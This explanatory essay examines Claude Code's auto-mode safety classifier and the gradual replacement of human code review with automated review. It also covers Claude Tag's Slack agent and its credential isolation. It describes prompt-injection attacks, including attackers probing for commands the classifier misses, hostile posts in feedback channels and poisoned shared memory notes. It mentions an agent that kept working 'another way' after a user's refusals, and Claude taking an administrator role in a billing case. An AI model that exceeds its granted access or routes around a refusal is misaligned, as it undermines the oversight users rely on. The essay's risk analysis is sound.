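When the study came out in August, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection than about accidents, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. After Rehberger's attack, Willison agreed with him that a sandbox was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

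Like auto mode, people aren't deterministic, and they did much worse in the study. That is a good argument against going back to manual prompts, but Willison doesn't want to do that. He compares auto mode with a sandbox, and none of Anthropic's August tests made that comparison.

His distinction between accidents and attacks affects how much a high average catch rate helps. An agent that makes mistakes isn't looking for commands that the classifier will miss, so a high catch rate reduces the damage. Attackers do look for those commands, and once they find one that works, they can use it against many users. The classifier's success with other commands doesn't protect those users.

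Even if such an attacker fools the classifier, a sandbox limits what they can reach. But it can't check whether the user wanted an action that falls within those limits. For example, a sandbox that let the agent manage cloud accounts wouldn't have stopped Claude from taking the administrator role in Anthropic's billing case. Claude Code can use both defences at once, and they address different failures. Willison's argument is a strong reason to use both if a team's agent reads material from strangers.

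### Losing the chance to say no

Wu remembered refusing prompts in order to redirect Claude, and a user who moves to auto mode loses those opportunities. The tests counted harmful actions or successful attacks, so none of them measured that loss. An agent that spent an hour safely fixing the wrong bug would not have counted against auto mode.

Developers intervene more often to correct the agent's work than to prevent harm. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A check that deals only with risky commands doesn't address the two more common reasons.

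Auto mode users can still interrupt Claude and redirect it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted more often. These users seem to have replaced approving each command with interrupting. However, a user has to be watching to interrupt, whereas an approval prompt stops the agent even when she is away from her desk.

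Refusing a command is also a clumsy way to correct an agent. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach. In auto mode, users can already do this with a written instruction, because the classifier takes account of what they have said.

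In the survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to consult them before it touched critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask if their instructions were ambiguous. A team can use ask rules to make Claude check with them before it touches much of that code. But Claude can only ask about an ambiguous instruction if it notices the ambiguity, and it has no reason to ask if it has misread the request without realising it.

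## Reviewing finished code and letting Claude start work itself

Approving an agent's actions and reviewing the code it writes are separate checks. A permission prompt, or auto mode in its place, checks one action before it runs. Code review comes later, when somebody decides whether to merge a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes, into the main code. Claude could run only harmless commands and still write a function that charges customers twice, or delete a database while writing a flawless function.

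Auto mode lets most edits through unchecked, so the PR may be the first time anyone looks at the new code. In July 2026, Willison asked Wu whether a human reviewed every line of Claude Code's production code. She replied that her team was trying to move to "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop".

In the Latent Space interview a year earlier, Cherny estimated that Claude had written 80 to 90% of Claude Code, and Wu added that there was "a lot of human code review though". Since then, the share of the code that people read has changed more than the share that Claude writes.

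### Three times as much code

Wu explained the pressure on reviewers in a conversation with the engineer Addy Osmani at AI Codecon, an event run by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly three times as much code as a year earlier, and reviewing it had become the main constraint. Without a change, she said, junior engineers would submit one pull request after another while senior engineers were "drowning in AI-generated stuff" and unsure how well anyone had tested it.

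Anthropic made the engineer who submits a PR responsible for it from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release. Colleagues still looked at most PRs, but they skimmed for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumed the code worked.

That assumption is reasonable only if automated review finds nearly all the bugs. Wu's team plotted how many bugs the review found against the number of agents and how thoroughly they worked, then chose one of the most thorough versions. Five to ten agents examine a PR in parallel, each with a slightly different task, and the system removes duplicate findings. The agents also read code outside the proposed change. While an engineer was reorganising encryption code, they found an older bug in how cached keys were handled, which would have undone his work. In another case, they noticed that a routine change to authentication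 code had a bad side effect. According to O'Reilly's write-up, engineers reading by hand would probably have missed both.

Extra agents help only if they miss different bugs. If each agent missed 30% of bugs independently, all five would miss only about one bug in 400. Giving the agents different tasks should reduce the overlap in what they miss. But the reviewers and the agent that wrote most of the code all run on Claude, so a mistake about how a library works could appear in the code and in every review.

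### Ending human review a few files at a time

Anthropic needed more than six months before automated review alone could approve changes to what Wu called the outer layers of the product. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then looked for files where automated review was catching every issue and stopped reviewing those by hand. After each later incident, the team traced the fault to the PR responsible and worked out how automated review could catch it. The team also added the PR to a permanent test set, so that later changes to the reviewer would not make it miss the same fault again.

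Critical changes to the core still go to a code owner, the engineer who must approve any change to a given part of the code. Shihipar's example was the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. An earlier version included an instruction to always verify front-end changes, meaning changes to what users see. Wu said this was usually good advice but wrong for a quick fix to a few words of text. An automated bug search might well pass such an instruction because it wouldn't make the program crash.

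Suppose that over several months, people find 40 problems in changes to the screen that lists a user's past sessions. Automated review finds all 40 too, so the team stops reviewing those files by hand. Claude then writes a PR that lets users search the list. Automated review confirms that the search returns the right sessions, and the PR is merged.

The next day, Claude Code freezes for anyone with thousands of past sessions, because the search rereads all of them each time the user types a letter. The team traces the freeze to the PR, tells the reviewer to consider how code behaves with large amounts of data, and adds the PR to the test set, so a future version of the reviewer that misses this fault will fail the test. If the same PR had changed the system prompt, the code owner would have had to approve it first.

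### Faults that aren't in the test set

The next fault in those files may have nothing to do with speed. For example, the search might also show text from sessions the user has deleted. If no past incident involved deleted data, the reviewer could score perfectly on the test set and still miss this fault, and the team would find out when a user complained.

The clean record that justified ending human review is also weaker evidence than it seems. A reviewer that misses 7% of problems would still catch 40 out of 40 about 5% of the time. If a team checks dozens of groups of files and picks the ones with perfect records, a few of those records will probably be due to luck. Once people stop reading those files, the team also can't compare the reviewer's findings with theirs, and it learns of a missed bug only if the bug causes trouble. Having people review a random one in twenty of these PRs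 would preserve some of that comparison with little work. Wu didn't mention doing this.

Willison said he knew from experience which tasks he could trust Opus 4.8 with, but a new model might make mistakes that the old one didn't. Wu answered that her team runs the whole test set on each new model and makes sure it does strictly better, so that it can replace the old one. This works for faults the team already knows about. But the test set is built from incidents, so it can't cover any new kind of mistake in the code the new model writes until that kind of mistake has caused an incident.

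Some faults never cause an incident, so an incident review won't catch them. Wu said that Claude still lacked taste in interface design, and that the spacing on a screen might be off even when a feature worked as specified. A human reviewer skimming the PR might notice. Anthropic can also catch these faults through its own staff, who get new versions many times a day and whose feedback channel gets a new message every five to ten minutes. The company releases a feature only if enough of those staff keep using it. A company whose staff don't use its product all day would have to rely on its customers to notice such faults.

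Wu gave no incident figures on stage, so her account describes a sensible procedure without showing how well it worked. The most informative figure would be incidents per thousand PRs in the same files, before and after people stopped reviewing them. A simple count of incidents wouldn't be enough, because three times as much code with the same fault rate produces three times as many faults. Comparing the outer layers with the core wouldn't show how well the procedure worked either, because the team kept human review for the riskiest code.

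### Claude Tag and work that nobody requested

Wu told Osmani about a small bug she had introduced in how prompts and automatic suggestions interacted. When she got around to fixing it, her Claude found that a colleague's Claude had already landed a fix. The colleague had scheduled Claude Code to search the feedback channel for reports that had gone unanswered for 24 hours and open a PR for each.

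Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat program Slack, lets a whole team set up this kind of arrangement. It had been out for about a week when Wu spoke to Willison. Anyone in a channel can direct it. A team can also tell it once to watch for bug reports, propose a fix for each and alert the engineer who last worked on that code, and it will keep doing this for as long as the channel exists.

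Wu said that Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag now landed 65% of the product engineering team's PRs. The figure doesn't show how many of those PRs Claude started unasked. It presumably includes PRs from sessions she described in which she asks for a first attempt at a feature, a designer adjusts it and an engineer finishes it. It also counts PRs rather than the amount or difficulty of the work, and Wu still recommended Claude Code for the most complex tasks. She didn't say how many of the PRs a person had reviewed.

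When Claude starts the work, it is less clear who should understand the result. Wu told Osmani that engineers were still expected to understand every line an agent writes, because otherwise they couldn't rule out "unknown security vulnerabilities" or respond quickly to an incident. An engineer who finds ten fixes she never requested has to work out from the code what they are for, and she may be responsible for them only because she was the last person to edit those files.

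By default, auto mode blocks merging PRs that no human has approved. Customers who want to rely on automated review alone for approval must either remove that block or have a person do the merging.

### Keys the agent can use but not read

An agent that reads a feedback channel is open to prompt injection by anyone who can post there. Shihipar gave this as a reason for companies not to build their own Slack agents. He said Claude Tag relies on several layers of defence, including auto mode, and that Anthropic also trains its models against such attacks.

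Wu also described a limit on credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other services. Her example was Datadog, which companies use to monitor their software. When Claude Code runs in one of Anthropic's remote environments and sends a request to Datadog, a separate system adds the key as the request leaves. Claude gets the data but never sees the key, so an attacker who tricks Claude can't make it reveal the key. The attacker could still make Claude misuse Datadog in any way the key permits, so the key should permit as little as possible. A company can also give Claude Tag its own identity instead of letting it act as one of the employees. Shihipar said this makes its actions easier to audit.

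These measures limit what the agent can do in other services, but Wu wanted it to read widely inside the company. She said Claude Tag works best when most Slack channels are public, because it can then search all of them for context. It also keeps a text file of shared memory for each channel, which every session there can add to. This saves people from repeating their preferences, but a mistaken or malicious note could affect later sessions for everyone in the channel.

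Her other example was trusted devices, an option for people who use remote control. Remote control lets someone direct a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone or browser. Wu hadn't seen the need for it until she learned that many people plug in their laptops at night, lock the screens and keep working from the couch. One obvious risk is that anyone who gets into a user's account might be able to direct an agent on that user's computer. Wu said only that trusted devices were for people who wanted to be safer. Judging by the name, the user probably decides which devices may connect.

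### Supervising agents that set up their own work

Wu expected Claude to take over more of the decision to start work. In May 2026 she told TechCrunch that the next step was a Claude that understands what a person works on and "just sets up some of these automations for you", according to NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them*. With Claude Tag, a person writes the instruction to watch a channel. In the next step Wu described, Claude would propose or create that instruction, and the user might have to find out what it covers.

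She also said in that interview that people would still need expertise to supervise agents and recognise their mistakes. When she spoke to Osmani, she imagined someone overseeing five or six agent tasks at once, much as a senior engineer manages a queue of PRs. But senior engineers learned to judge PRs by writing and reading a lot of code, and newcomers would do less of both under her plans.

Wu's advice to junior engineers partly addresses this. She suggests they ask Claude Code to explain the codebase, take its answers to a senior engineer, and add whatever was missing to the project's standing instructions for Claude. She compared Claude to an intern the engineer is trying to train. The senior engineer is essential because a beginner can't tell a wrong explanation from a right one. But checking the answers takes up senior engineers' time, and automated review was meant to reduce their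 workload.

Her team planned on the assumption that models would keep improving. *Lessons from Cat Wu*, a collection of her remarks, quotes her as saying the team taught everyone that "AI will just continue to get better". That helps explain why she treated human review as something to phase out. But better models still need supervisors who understand the work, especially if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

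According to 凤凰网, when Wu joined OpenAI in November 2026, she wrote that she hoped to build agents that support individuals and teams while leaving them in control, so that people have more time for the work and life they love. She did not say how the agents would do this. Control could mean approving each action, or only being able to stop an agent and undo what it did. At Anthropic, her team could rely on code owners, a test set and colleagues who reported faults within minutes. Her new job also covers consumer products, and most of their users have none of these.
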